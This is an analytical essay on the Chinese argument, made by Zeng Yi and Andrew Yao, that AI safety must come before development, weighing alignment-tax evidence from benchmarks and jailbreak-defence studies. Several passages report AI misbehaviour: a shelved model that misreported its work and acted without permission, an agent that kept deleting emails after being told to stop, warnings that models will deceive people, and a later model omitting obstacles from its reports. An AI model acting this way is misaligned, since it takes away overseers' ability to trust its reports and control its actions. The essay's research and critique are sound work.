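# The Chinese case for AI safety as a prerequisite for development

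## What have Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao said about safety and development?

Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao are Chinese computer scientists who argue that artificial intelligence (AI) can develop well only if people make it safe. Zeng rejects outright the common view in industry and government that safety and progress conflict because strict rules slow a company down and a company in a hurry takes more risks. Yao's remarks suggest that he agrees. "Prerequisite" is a fair description of their idea, but not a quotation. Zeng also claims that a developer can make a model highly safe with no real loss of its ability to solve problems, which is a claim that experiments can test.

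### The two men and their institutions

Zeng works on brain-inspired AI and on the philosophy, ethics and safety of AI. He was a researcher for years at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and by mid-2026 he held a chair at Renmin University of China. SCAI's *Yi ZENG* (2025), a short profile, lists a seat on China's national committee for AI governance and expert roles at the United Nations, UNESCO and the World Health Organization. He is also the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, or Beijing-AISI, whose staff monitor risks, evaluate models, design safeguards and work with partners on their own "safe" foundation models. Beijing-AISI describes its aim as "a solid safety foundation for AI innovation and applications", which reflects Zeng's argument that innovation rests on safety.

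Yao won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, in 2000 for work on the theory of computation, and is the only Chinese scientist to hold it. He moved from Shanghai to the United States in 1967, spent time at several American universities, and returned to China in 2004 to join Tsinghua University (Jin 2025, *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). In 2023 he helped start the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists.

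MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) identifies both Zeng and Yao as leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which was founded in February 2025 and serves as China's AI safety institute. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that the association had raised the standing of experts who seem genuinely worried about catastrophic risk.

### Alignment tax and *anquan*

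Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for whatever a developer gives up to make a system safe. Safety training, for example, is further training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. If a model solves 80 out of 100 problems before this training and 77 afterwards, the tax on capability is three points. The developer may also spend money on the extra training and testing, or lose time if a release has to wait. A method can have no tax of one kind and a large tax of another. The tax can even be negative, if the safer model is also better.

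The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". An English speaker would usually say "safety" for a model that harms people by accident or escapes control, and "security" for hackers, leaks or threats to the state. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, a translation of a Chinese research report, keeps both words with a slash between them. Other translators choose one word or the other each time. The English version of one of Zeng's interviews uses "safety" for what must come first, but "security issues" for privacy leaks and disinformation. A Chinese speaker who puts *anquan* before development may therefore have in mind anything from data protection to human extinction, and only the context shows which, though Zeng usually means the whole range.

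### Zeng from 2023 to early 2026

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in work on AI more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than a thousand people signed, including Zeng. 沈 (2023) asked him why in *对话曾毅*, an interview that the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily published on 12 May. He answered that generative AI was moving so fast that a potential risk could become a real one within weeks. He said companies were all building large models, but few had anything to say about preventing harm. He thought developers had begun too early and too aggressively, when society was not ready. He thought six months would be too short, but much better than no preparation.

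He said that AI governance had gone from an optional question to a required one, a remark that best sums up his early position. He was referring to school exams, where students may skip some questions but must answer others. In the same answer, he said that every step forward in the technology needs a step forward in ethics and safety. That would have safety and development advance together, which is not quite the same as a pause, where safety work comes first and development resumes later.

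Liang Zheng, a governance scholar at Tsinghua, took a calmer view in the same newspaper. Liang told Shen that carmakers had fitted brakes before cars reached a mass market, and were still adding protections such as airbags more than a century after the car's invention. By that analogy, some safety measures have to come first, but many can wait until people have seen what accidents happen. Liang conceded that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies had.

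Zeng took a milder tone the following year. He spoke in September 2024 at a Beijing seminar of the World Internet Conference, a body that China hosts, and published the argument as an essay, International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation*. (The essay page dates the seminar to 13 September, but the notice of his remarks, World Internet Conference's *Zeng Yi* (2024), gives 3 September and appeared on the 6th, so the earlier date must be right.) He wrote that the goal of safety and governance is "to ensure the steady and healthy development of AI". On this view, safety serves development and doesn't require anyone to stop anything. Developers and regulators mostly react to risks that have already appeared, and he asked them to study the mechanisms inside models and build safety frameworks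 beforehand. He also wrote that no country's AI could guarantee absolute safety, and that countries with more advanced AI were seeing more incidents.

Zeng Yi gave a lecture at Peking University's Yenching Academy on 5 November 2025. According to the academy's account, *Zeng Yi*, he argued for using AI within set boundaries, with particular restraint where the stakes are high, and said that unbounded expansion should not be the ultimate goal.

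Zeng gave the firmest version of this argument in an interview with Peng Fei, a commentator at People's Daily, the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Committee. The interview appeared in Chinese on 9 January 2026 as *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (彭 and 曾, 2026), and China Daily published English excerpts on 12 February as *Superintelligence development* (2026). Zeng said safety "must be the first priority" in developing superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence in every respect, and that developers should not lower guardrails for fear of weakening a model's capabilities. He thought that a repeated cycle of attack, defence and evaluation could deal with familiar problems such as privacy leaks. He was much less confident about aligning a superintelligence with human wishes, and expected the standard method, in which people rate a model's answers and training rewards the ones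 they prefer, to fail. He concluded that it was "better to slow down a bit to lay a solid foundation for safety".

Zeng's claim in the interview is about priorities. He advises keeping guardrails even if they reduce capability, and he accepts slower development. Citing the interview as evidence that safety requires no such sacrifices is a misreading.

### The Capitol Hill panel

On 30 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders chaired a public discussion in Washington titled "Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence and International Cooperation". I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) lists four speakers: Zeng; Xue Lan of Tsinghua; Max Tegmark of MIT, who founded the Future of Life Institute; and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*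 includes a transcript.

Sanders asked whether people exaggerate when they speak of extinction, and cited Yao's phrase "existential risks" as an example. Zeng did not think so. He said that he, Tegmark and Xue all supported a public statement against building superintelligence. He repeated his reason for supporting it, which was that there is no scientific evidence that such a system could be kept safe enough to rule out catastrophe, and no practical method for doing so. He added that present systems could also cause a catastrophe, because people credit them with an understanding they lack.

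Zeng also argued that an AI with a mathematical proof of total safety may be impossible. He inferred this from the work of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing, who showed that mathematics could not be made complete, consistent and decidable, as David Hilbert had hoped early in the twentieth century. The inference is loose, because Turing's result rules out one procedure that settles such questions for every possible program, but does not rule out a proof about a particular program. Zeng's practical conclusion, that developers should "maximize the level of safety before we move up", does not depend on the theorem. It requires a high degree of safety, though not perfection, before developers move to the next level of capability.

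He told Sanders, "I'm not saying we shouldn't have powerful AI," but objected that its present design takes too little account of society. He described AI as a mirror because each of the 94 classes of AI risk in his institute's catalogue has a counterpart in human conduct, which models learn from human data.

When Sanders asked Xue what China was doing, Xue said it was "trying to balance between innovation and safety". This is the usual official phrasing, and Zeng rejected the word "balance" six months later.

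The American reaction was mostly hostile, and mostly about China. As Pekingnology recounts, Fox News wrote that Sanders was drawing scrutiny for "cozying up to Chinese AI governance officials". A Washington Post editorial dismissed his hopes of working with China on AI as a dangerous "fantasy". Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, wrote that the real danger to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. The critics' worry that a slower America might hand the lead to a rival is serious, but it doesn't answer Zeng's point that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, and none of the critics Pekingnology quotes tried to answer it.

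华侨网's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026) reports that Zeng told the World Peace Forum in Beijing on 4 July that people will never build a mathematically safe AI, and so should never let AI make their decisions for them. In the spring he had said only that they may never build one. *人工智能安全风险凸显 业内专家共议“让AI做成好事”* (招, 刘 and 孔, 2026) reports his warning three weeks later, at the annual meeting of the China Association for Science and Technology, that AI without a framework of safety constraints carries marked risk. His team had by then listed 176 patterns of bad human behaviour and found fewer than 30 of them in current models. He regarded the rest as future dangers and argued that scattered, single-point defences could not cover them.

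### "Fish and bear's paw": the claim of little cost

Zeng made the claim about capability in Chinese, in an interview with the state news site Guangming Online during the World Internet Conference's summit at Wuzhen. He chairs the conference's committee on AI. The site published the interview on 5 November 2026 as *乌镇声音｜曾毅：“安全这件事，鱼与熊掌可以兼得”* (邢, 2026). The headline quotes Zeng as saying that with safety, one can have both the fish and the bear's paw. He was reversing a saying from Mencius, who wrote that he liked both but would give up the fish if he could not have the two together. Chinese speakers use the saying much as English speakers talk of having one's cake and eating it.

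Responding to the view that development and safety need balancing, he said that this view needs correcting and that the two should advance side by side. He said scientific research had already proved that making a model highly safe causes no real loss in its ability to solve problems. A highly safe model, he said, could also reach "a better problem-solving rate".

With that last phrase, Zeng may mean that safety work itself makes models better at solving problems, which would be a negative alignment tax, or only that a very safe model can go on improving, which is much weaker. 邢 links the claim to research by Zeng and his team, but the article contains no percentages, model or test names, or study titles, so a reader cannot tell how much safer the models became or how anyone measured "no real loss".

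The claim is also narrower than the headline, since it concerns problem-solving and leaves out money and time. Zeng's proposals in the interview suggest he knows that somebody has to pay for safety. He argued that if companies concentrate on development, government should provide safety infrastructure as a public service, finding hidden hazards and helping companies fix them. He also wanted countries to tell one another about safety incidents so that they don't duplicate work. Under this scheme, companies would spend less on safety partly because the state would cover some of the costs.

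In a People's Daily interview in January, Zeng asked developers to keep their guardrails even if capability suffered. At Wuzhen in November, he told them that capability would not suffer. The later claim makes his case easier to accept but also easier to attack, because measurements could prove it wrong. If they do, his January argument still stands, though it will appeal to fewer companies.

### Yao and the International Dialogues

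Yao has said less in public than Zeng, and much of his influence has come through joint statements. 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) names the four founders of IDAIS: Yao, his fellow Turing laureate Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua. They held the first dialogue at Oxford in October 2023. Meetings followed in Beijing and Venice in 2024, Shanghai in July 2025 and London in April 2026. The Shanghai participants called on governments and researchers to keep AI systems under human control and in line with human values. The London participants warned of a more immediate danger, that on current trends groups with little technical skill could master some state-level methods of cyberattack within a year. Zeng is not a founder of IDAIS, but the statements he has signed include the 2023 pause letter.

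Yao also co-authored an article published in *Science* in May 2024. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) warned that companies were moving towards general-purpose systems that act and pursue goals on their own, with risks up to an irreversible loss of human control. In 2025, according to MIRI, Yao described one way humans could lose control: "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people."

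Yao's fullest remarks on safety and development come from an interview at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which Jin reported on 28 July 2025. Yao said that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, was arriving faster than expected and would bring many commercial uses. He said safety mattered all the more because the technology lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design. Theorists like Yao normally ask for proof of how an algorithm will behave. The designer of a sorting algorithm, for example, can prove that it will put any list in order and how many steps it will need at most. Nobody writes the rules of a large neural network in that way. Its behaviour comes from training on data, and testers learn how it responds only to the inputs they try, so companies sell these systems without such a proof.

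Yao added that nobody can predict how AI will change society, but that people everywhere can enjoy a better life "as long as safety governance is well-implemented". This is the closest he comes in the interview to calling safety a prerequisite, and the wording is Jin's English paraphrase. Taken literally, "as long as" means that good governance is sufficient for a better life, whereas a prerequisite is a necessary condition. Given what he has signed, Yao may well believe that good governance is necessary too, but that is a stronger claim than the one Jin reports.

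## What does it mean to call safety a prerequisite?

Calling safety a "prerequisite" for AI development can mean three things, and Zeng's statements include elements of all three. The priority claim is a rule that developers should not build what they cannot make safe. The causal claim is a prediction that unsafe AI will lose the public's trust or cause disasters, and that development will fail as a result. The technical claim is that developers can make a model safe without losing much capability. Each claim needs its own evidence, because any one of them can be true while the other two are false.

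### Three claims in one word

In October 2023, Yao and Zeng both signed the joint statement from the first IDAIS meeting, which made the priority claim. The full text is in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a release from Russell's research centre at Berkeley. The signatories wanted "red lines" that would require the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed them. Developers of the most advanced models would have to show, both during training and before release, "to regulators' satisfaction", that their systems would not cross the lines. Russell said more bluntly that developers who cannot demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." This requirement makes safety a strictly necessary condition for building or deploying a system, and it goes further than anything Yao told Jin in 2025.

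Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) make the causal claim in *Towards AI-45° Law*, a position paper from Shanghai AI Laboratory. They warn that when capability gets ahead of safety, the public may lose trust in AI and adopt less of it. They support this prediction with reasoning, not data. Zeng's claim at Wuzhen is the technical one.

Each of the three claims can be true without the other two, as some invented cases show. Suppose a model helps fraudsters empty pensioners' accounts in countries where its maker sells nothing. The maker's business thrives, and a fix would reduce the model's capability by a fifth. The causal and technical claims are false here, but the priority claim may still be true, because the maker should not have built the model. Now suppose a chatbot makes embarrassing but harmless mistakes, customers leave, and a fix would make the chatbot much less capable. Only the causal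 claim is true in this case. Finally, suppose a filter stops a translation app from swearing without making it less accurate, but nobody was in danger and few users would have left. Only the technical claim is true of the app.

The technical claim is the most likely to win over a company, but it doesn't support the priority claim. Developers would hardly need a rule that puts safety first unless safety required them to give something up.

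### A condition, a balance and a line at 45 degrees

Treating safety as a prerequisite for development means refusing any gain that would take a system below a minimum level of safety. A system that reaches the minimum meets the prerequisite, even if it could be made safer. Someone who instead weighs safety against development would accept a little more danger for a large enough gain, but might also give up a little development for extra safety above the minimum.

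Yang and colleagues propose a different relation, arguing that capability and safety should ideally improve at the same rate. They draw this as a 45-degree line on a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical. Their "law" is a recommendation about how AI should develop. They allow developers to stray from the line within a certain range, but don't specify how wide that range is.

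They place current AI well below the line and call it "crippled AI", meaning that it is powerful but fragile. They blame developers' habit of adding protections one at a time, after somebody has found a flaw. Red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, finds particular flaws but cannot cover every threat. People can tamper with the watermarks that identify AI-generated content. Guardrails added afterwards often make a system less flexible and usable. With this last point they concede an alignment tax, at least for late additions, which is hard to reconcile with Zeng's claim at Wuzhen.

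A system below the line does not have to stop at once. Yang and colleagues set a "Yellow Line" as an early warning, and models past it need much stricter assurance than the basic testing required before it. Further down and to the right is the "Red Line", where the consequences could be catastrophic and irreversible. Its contents, taken from IDAIS, cover AI that copies or improves itself without human control, seeks power, helps to develop weapons, carries out cyberattacks or deceives people. The law therefore includes a prerequisite, because no gain in capability justifies crossing the Red Line.

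The 45-degree line is meaningful only if safety and capability are measured in a common unit. Nobody has such a unit, so a developer could put almost any model on the line by rescaling one axis. Equal rates of improvement would also not be enough for today's systems, because a model that starts below the line would stay below it. Developers would have to raise safety faster than capability until they caught up.

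At Wuzhen, Zeng said that safety and development should advance side by side, which is close to the idea of the 45-degree line. On the Sanders panel, he said that developers should maximise safety before they "move up", which makes safety a prerequisite. The two statements are consistent if the prerequisite applies again at every level. A developer who raises safety a step before each step in capability follows a staircase along the 45-degree line and never falls below it.

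### The argument, premise by premise

Neither man has set out the prerequisite argument formally. A fair reconstruction has four premises:

1. A sufficiently capable AI system could do harm that nobody can reverse.
2. Nobody yet knows how to keep such a system safe.
3. That harm would be worse than whatever people lose by waiting.
4. Developers can tell whether a system is safe enough before they build or release it.

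It follows that they should wait until they can show that it is.

This argument differs from ordinary product safety because it concerns irreversible harm. Liang Zheng's comparison with cars works well when people can repair the damage, because developers can then learn from accidents. The argument is therefore strong for superintelligence and weak for a chatbot that gets train times wrong. Zeng would also apply it to some current systems that people trust too much.

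The second premise has good support among the people who work on the problem. In Pekingnology's transcript of the Sanders panel, David Krueger recalls asking a workshop full of researchers whether anyone thought they had solved how to tell if a model has the right goals, and nobody raised a hand. Max Tegmark added that he had given up his research on the inner workings of models because companies were much closer to building something uncontrollable than scientists were to understanding it. A show of hands is weak evidence, but these specialists had good reason to announce a solution if they had one.

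The third premise depends on how much harm waiting does. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a post by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman dated 30 November 2026, argues for limits on superintelligence but also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", citing treatments for disease and defence against cyberattacks. A patient who dies before a treatment arrives has suffered an irreversible harm too. If the danger is human extinction, a delay of a few years looks like the smaller loss even when the probability is small. For lesser disasters, somebody has to compare the two losses, and safety is then balanced against development instead of being a prerequisite for it. The premise also assumes that waiting prevents the harm, which it may not do if a rival builds the same system anyway.

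Without the fourth premise, the prerequisite becomes a ban, since no developer could ever meet it.

### How safe is safe enough?

A prerequisite needs a threshold, and "maximise safety" doesn't set one. If a lab can always make its model slightly safer, it would never move on to further development. If it stops because it decides the next improvement isn't worth making, it has balanced safety against development. Zeng's other phrase, "safe enough", describes a threshold, but he has not said what it is.

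He does reject one candidate, a mathematical proof of complete safety, because of the work of Gödel and Turing. He told Sanders that "maybe we cannot create a 100% safe AI", and in the next sentence called this "a scientific fact", a stronger claim than "maybe" supports.

Gödel proved in 1931 that if a consistent set of axioms is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and a computer could list them, there are some statements that nobody can prove or refute from those axioms. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the answer, looping forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "loops". Either answer would be wrong, so the checker cannot exist.

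The same difficulty affects safety. Adding one harmful action to the end of any harmless program creates a new program that does harm only if the original one stops. A perfect safety checker for all programs would therefore solve Turing's problem, which is impossible.

Zeng may well be right that developers will not get a proof of total safety, but Gödel's and Turing's results are not the reason. A developer doesn't need a checker that works for all programs, and some programs are easy to check. Anyone can prove that a program that prints the number 7 and then stops will stop. If a language model has fixed weights and a limit on the length of its input and output, a tester could in principle try every input. In practice there are too many, since a vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces allows 10^5,000 different inputs that are 1,000 pieces long. Proofs can sometimes cover many inputs at once,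 but they need an exact statement of what to prove, and nobody has written down "never misleads a person" as a mathematical property.

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power write "safety cases", which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

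A safety case gives the prerequisite a workable threshold, but applying it takes judgement, so it matters who assesses the case. A company that assesses its own has a conflict of interest. The IDAIS signatories gave the job to regulators.

### Capability, money and time

In the first IDAIS statement, signatories also asked leading developers for "a minimum spending commitment of one third of their AI R&D" on safety, and asked governments to fund academic and non-profit work on safety and governance in at least the same proportion. A lab with an AI R&D budget of $3 billion would have to spend at least $1 billion on safety. Even if that work didn't lower the model's benchmark scores, the lab could have spent the money on making the model more capable. Delay is another drawback, which Zeng accepted in his January interview.

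A hypothetical lab expects its new model to earn $100 million a month for 12 months, after which it will be obsolete. Safety training would take three of those months and lower the model's benchmark score from 80 to 79, which would reduce sales by 1 per cent. The lab would earn $1,200 million if it skipped the training, but $99 million a month for nine months, or $891 million, if it did the training. The delay accounts for $300 million of the difference, and the lower score for $9 million. If Zeng is right that safety does not reduce capability, the lab avoids the $9 million loss but still loses $300 million to the delay.

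Suppose also that the rushed model has a 10 per cent chance of an accident that would cost the lab $5 billion, and that safety training cuts this chance to 2 per cent. The expected cost of accidents falls from $500 million to $100 million. The lab is now $91 million better off if it waits, so a lab with no competitor faces no trade-off between safety and profit.

In this version, the lab has an identical rival. If one lab waits while the other rushes, the one that rushes takes half of the other's customers for the remaining nine months. The table shows the first lab's expected earnings after accident costs, in millions of dollars.

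| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab waits** | 791 | 346 |
| **Lab rushes** | 1,150 | 700 |

Whatever the rival does, the lab earns more by rushing. Yet both labs would earn more if both waited (791 each) than if both rushed (700 each). A rule binding both labs would remove the trade-off, but neither can create it alone. OpenAI used similar reasoning in its November post. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company argued that a lab which holds back alone can lose ground, and that it proposed common thresholds. Customers could also change the result. Xue told Sanders that the real race was to develop the best model "that can be safe and reliable". If buyers chose on that basis, they would stay with the slower lab, and waiting could be profitable even without a rule.

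For society, the calculation includes harm to people who never bought the product. If the accident would also do $50 billion of damage to them, cutting its probability by eight percentage points is worth $4 billion, far more than either lab would lose by waiting. Society also loses three months' use of the model. That is a small loss for most products, but for a model that was finding new medicines, it could be large enough to make waiting the worse choice.

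### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that month, about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to press on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. In April, Krueger had described a small case of the second fault to Sanders, in which an AI agent kept deleting a Meta researcher's emails after repeatedly being told to stop.

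OpenAI put safety first when it shelved a more capable model that had failed its safety tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company sets "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users, as quoted in Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*.

The case is weaker evidence on the technical claim. Capability rose while honesty fell, so the two don't automatically improve together. But OpenAI turned to the safety of later models instead of repairing this one, and nobody outside the company knows how much a repair would have lowered its benchmark scores. The visible setback was a short delay. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the next Astra model, is dated 17 November, between two and seven weeks after the planned release.

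Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) recounts that OpenAI paused some work on models in August, just after Anthropic insisted that its own safeguards were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. In September their heads joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development, as one would expect if each lab were willing to wait provided its rivals did too. These events partly support the causal claim. Reports of AI systems going rogue brought scrutiny and some pauses, but they did not stop either company from developing new models or planning to go public.

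The release of GPT-6.2 Astra raises the threshold problem again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the system card, reports that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when it described its work. Seven weeks before the release, OpenAI had shelved another model partly because it gave users unreliable accounts of its work. The related fault in GPT-6.2 Astra may have been milder, but Jain's published remarks do not quantify the threshold, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model met it or OpenAI lowered it. Mowshowitz argues that unchanged scores amount to falling behind, because the challenge grows as models improve. On Yang and colleagues' graph, a model that gains capability while its safety stays the same moves further below the line.

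## How much capability does safety cost?

Experiments show that developers can make a language model much harder to misuse while lowering its scores on most capability tests by only a point or two. This is good evidence for Zeng's claim at Wuzhen that high safety brings no real loss in problem-solving. But one model in the strongest of these experiments lost much more, and the researchers had already discarded training runs that reduced capability too much. The experiments also didn't test a system capable enough to cause the disasters that worry Zeng most.

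Many published safety figures compare different models, so they don't measure how much capability a model loses when it is made safer. Suppose a rich lab builds a model that scores 90 on a capability test, and safety training lowers the score to 85. A poorer lab builds a model that scores 70 and skips safety training. The safer model still scores 15 points higher, so comparing the two hides the five points it lost. To measure that loss, researchers have to test the same model before and after they make it safer.

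### Comparing different models

In February 2026, Beijing-AISI made one of the broadest comparisons. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao et al., 2026), which Zeng co-wrote, sorts AI risks into 94 dimensions and tests 22 models. The basic dimensions include privacy, crime and hate speech. Others cover robots, scientific research, manipulation, the environment and catastrophe, and a last group covers eight industries, such as finance and medicine.

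For most tests, a second model, usually GPT-4o, classified each answer as safe or unsafe, and the score is the share of unsafe answers. For faults that might be hidden, such as flattery, the researchers compared the model's answers with and without pressure to please the user. Some dimensions have only about 20 test cases, so one answer can move a score by about five percentage points.

Seventeen of the 18 models in the basic content tests gave unsafe answers to fewer than 5 per cent of direct harmful requests. Under attack, the rates ranged from 0.07 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 45.33 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model that is safe in one respect may be unsafe in another. Claude Haiku 4.5 also had the lowest rate on catastrophic risks, at 11.95 per cent, but the highest on robot tasks, at 69.41 per cent. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate on robot tasks, at 9.02 per cent.

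Tong and colleagues did not plot safety against capability, but comparing older and newer models from the same developer is a rough substitute, since newer models are usually more capable. The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, on the basic content tests.

| Older model | Rate | Newer model | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.07 | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1.73 |
| Kimi K2 | 18.00 | Kimi K2.5 | 0.73 |
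| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.93 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.07 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 3.93 | Doubao Seed 1.8 | 4.60 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.67 | Qwen3-Max | 11.07 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.33 | Llama 4 Maverick | 30.47 |

Three newer models were safer and three were less safe, though the difference for Doubao is tiny. Capability and safety can clearly rise together, but they don't automatically.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version tuned for long reasoning. Attacks succeeded 45.33 per cent of the time against Speciale and 9.60 per cent against the ordinary version. Tong and colleagues link the difference to the alignment tax, on the theory that a model of fixed size has limited room for both reasoning and safety. But the alignment tax is capability lost to safety work, and here safety fell as capability rose. DeepSeek may simply have given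 Speciale less safety training. On catastrophic risks, Speciale was the safer of the two, giving unsafe answers 36.71 per cent of the time, compared with 56.32 per cent for the ordinary version.

A Huawei study of 32 models, *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), casts further doubt on the idea that reasoning makes models less safe. Its three safest models all reason before they answer. One of them has only 20 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while the largest model in the study has 235 billion. But the researchers found that later training can make a model less safe, as can distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs. They argued that developers should treat safety as an explicit constraint or a core objective at those stages.

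### A dial from Zeng's own group

In October 2024, Zeng's group published a before-and-after test in *Jailbreak Antidote* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). They adjusted each model's internal state while it was running, without retraining it.

They first gave the model harmless and harmful requests and recorded the list of numbers, *h*, with which it represents each one. They then found the direction, *d*, along which these lists varied most, and used it as a "safety direction" that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. For each new request, the method replaces *h* with

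*h* + α(*d* ⊙ *m*),

where α sets the strength of the push towards refusal. The mask *m* is a list of ones and zeros, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, so the zeros leave most of *h* untouched. Changing about 5 per cent of the numbers worked almost as well as changing them all.

Shen and colleagues tested nine models on 100 harmful requests with ten attack methods. They compared each adjusted model with the original on harmless requests, where a score of 50 means that the two did equally well. For Llama-3-70B, attack success fell from 38.6 per cent to zero, and the adjusted model scored 53.5 for usefulness. Eight of the nine models scored above 50, and the ninth, Gemma-2-9B, scored 47.4. The published results for two of the eight are identical except for one figure, which suggests a copying error. The adjustment added almost no running time. Three of the six rival defences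 lowered every model's usefulness score below 37, so the effect on usefulness depends heavily on the defence used.

These results fit Zeng's claim, though he may have had other work in mind. Yet when Shen and colleagues raised α, the models became safer but less useful, which the team called an "inherent trade-off". Zeng was a co-author, so he had acknowledged a trade-off two years before the Wuzhen interview. His claim and the trade-off can both be true if developers stop raising α before usefulness suffers. But the test used general requests, so it does not show whether the adjusted models could still solve hard problems.

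*Safety Instincts* (2025) covers harder tasks and actually trains models. Well-trained models are more confident when they refuse harmful requests than when they comply, so the method rewards confident answers and needs no human labels. The trained models blocked more than 89 per cent of attacks and kept their abilities in reasoning, coding and conversation. But too much of this training can make models refuse harmless requests.

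### ReSI and its selection rule

The strongest evidence for Zeng's claim comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, which proposed the AI-45° Law. The laboratory applied the law to a model called SafeWork-R1 in July 2025, aiming to develop safety and intelligence together. In October 2026, *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automated much of the search for good safety training.

Each round of ReSI starts with attacks on the current model. The system collects the attacks that succeed, tries several ways of training the model to resist them, and does a full training run with the most promising methods. It then keeps the version with the largest safety gain, if it passes a usefulness test, and the next round starts from that version.

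The table shows the four models' results before and after ReSI, in per cent. The attack, X-Teaming, was not used in training. GPQA-Diamond tests scientific reasoning, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge.

| Model | Attack success | Harmless requests answered | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 80.50 → 16.98 | 96.00 → 98.80 | 83.84 → 86.87 | 85.70 → 84.90 | 94.48 → 93.17 |
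| Ministral-3-14B | 100.00 → 27.67 | 96.00 → 93.20 | 71.21 → 66.16 | 73.40 → 70.10 | 86.45 → 84.77 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.74 → 37.74 | 96.40 → 98.40 | 87.37 → 88.38 | 87.20 → 86.30 | 95.76 → 93.69 |
| Safin-1 | 64.78 → 43.40 | 88.40 → 85.60 | 72.22 → 73.74 | 77.10 → 79.40 | 90.05 → 88.25 |

Attack success fell from 86.01 to 31.45 per cent on average. Among the four leading commercial and open models that Zheng and colleagues tested, GPT-5.6-Luna had the lowest rate, at 56.69 per cent. Most capability scores changed by about two points or less, and some rose. Instruction following fell for all four models, which suggests a small but real loss of capability.

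The usefulness test explains part of this success. ReSI rejects any version whose score for following instructions or answering harmless requests falls more than three percentage points below the original model's. In one case, a training run lowered Qwen's instruction-following score from 98 to 92 on a sample of 50 prompts, so ReSI rejected the result. Further training from that point raised the score to 96, and ReSI accepted the new version. If the researchers had stopped after the first run, they would have reported a six-point loss.

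Zeng's claim is about what developers can achieve, so selecting the best version doesn't undermine it. A company would also release its best version. But selection can favor a version that scored well by chance, and the samples that ReSI used to choose versions overlap with the final tests. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they ran each comparison only once. GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro are fairer tests because they weren't used to choose versions. The rejected runs also take computing power and time, so avoiding a loss of capability may increase a developer's bill or delay its release.

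ReSI also reverses the priorities of the prerequisite framing by requiring a model to stay useful and then making it as safe as that requirement allows. It would reject a much safer model that lost four points on instruction following, whereas Zeng advised in January that the guardrails be kept even if capability suffered. For all four models, the process ended when no further version passed. The unseen attack still succeeded between 17 and 43 per cent of the time, so the results are hard to describe as highly safe.

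### Larger losses

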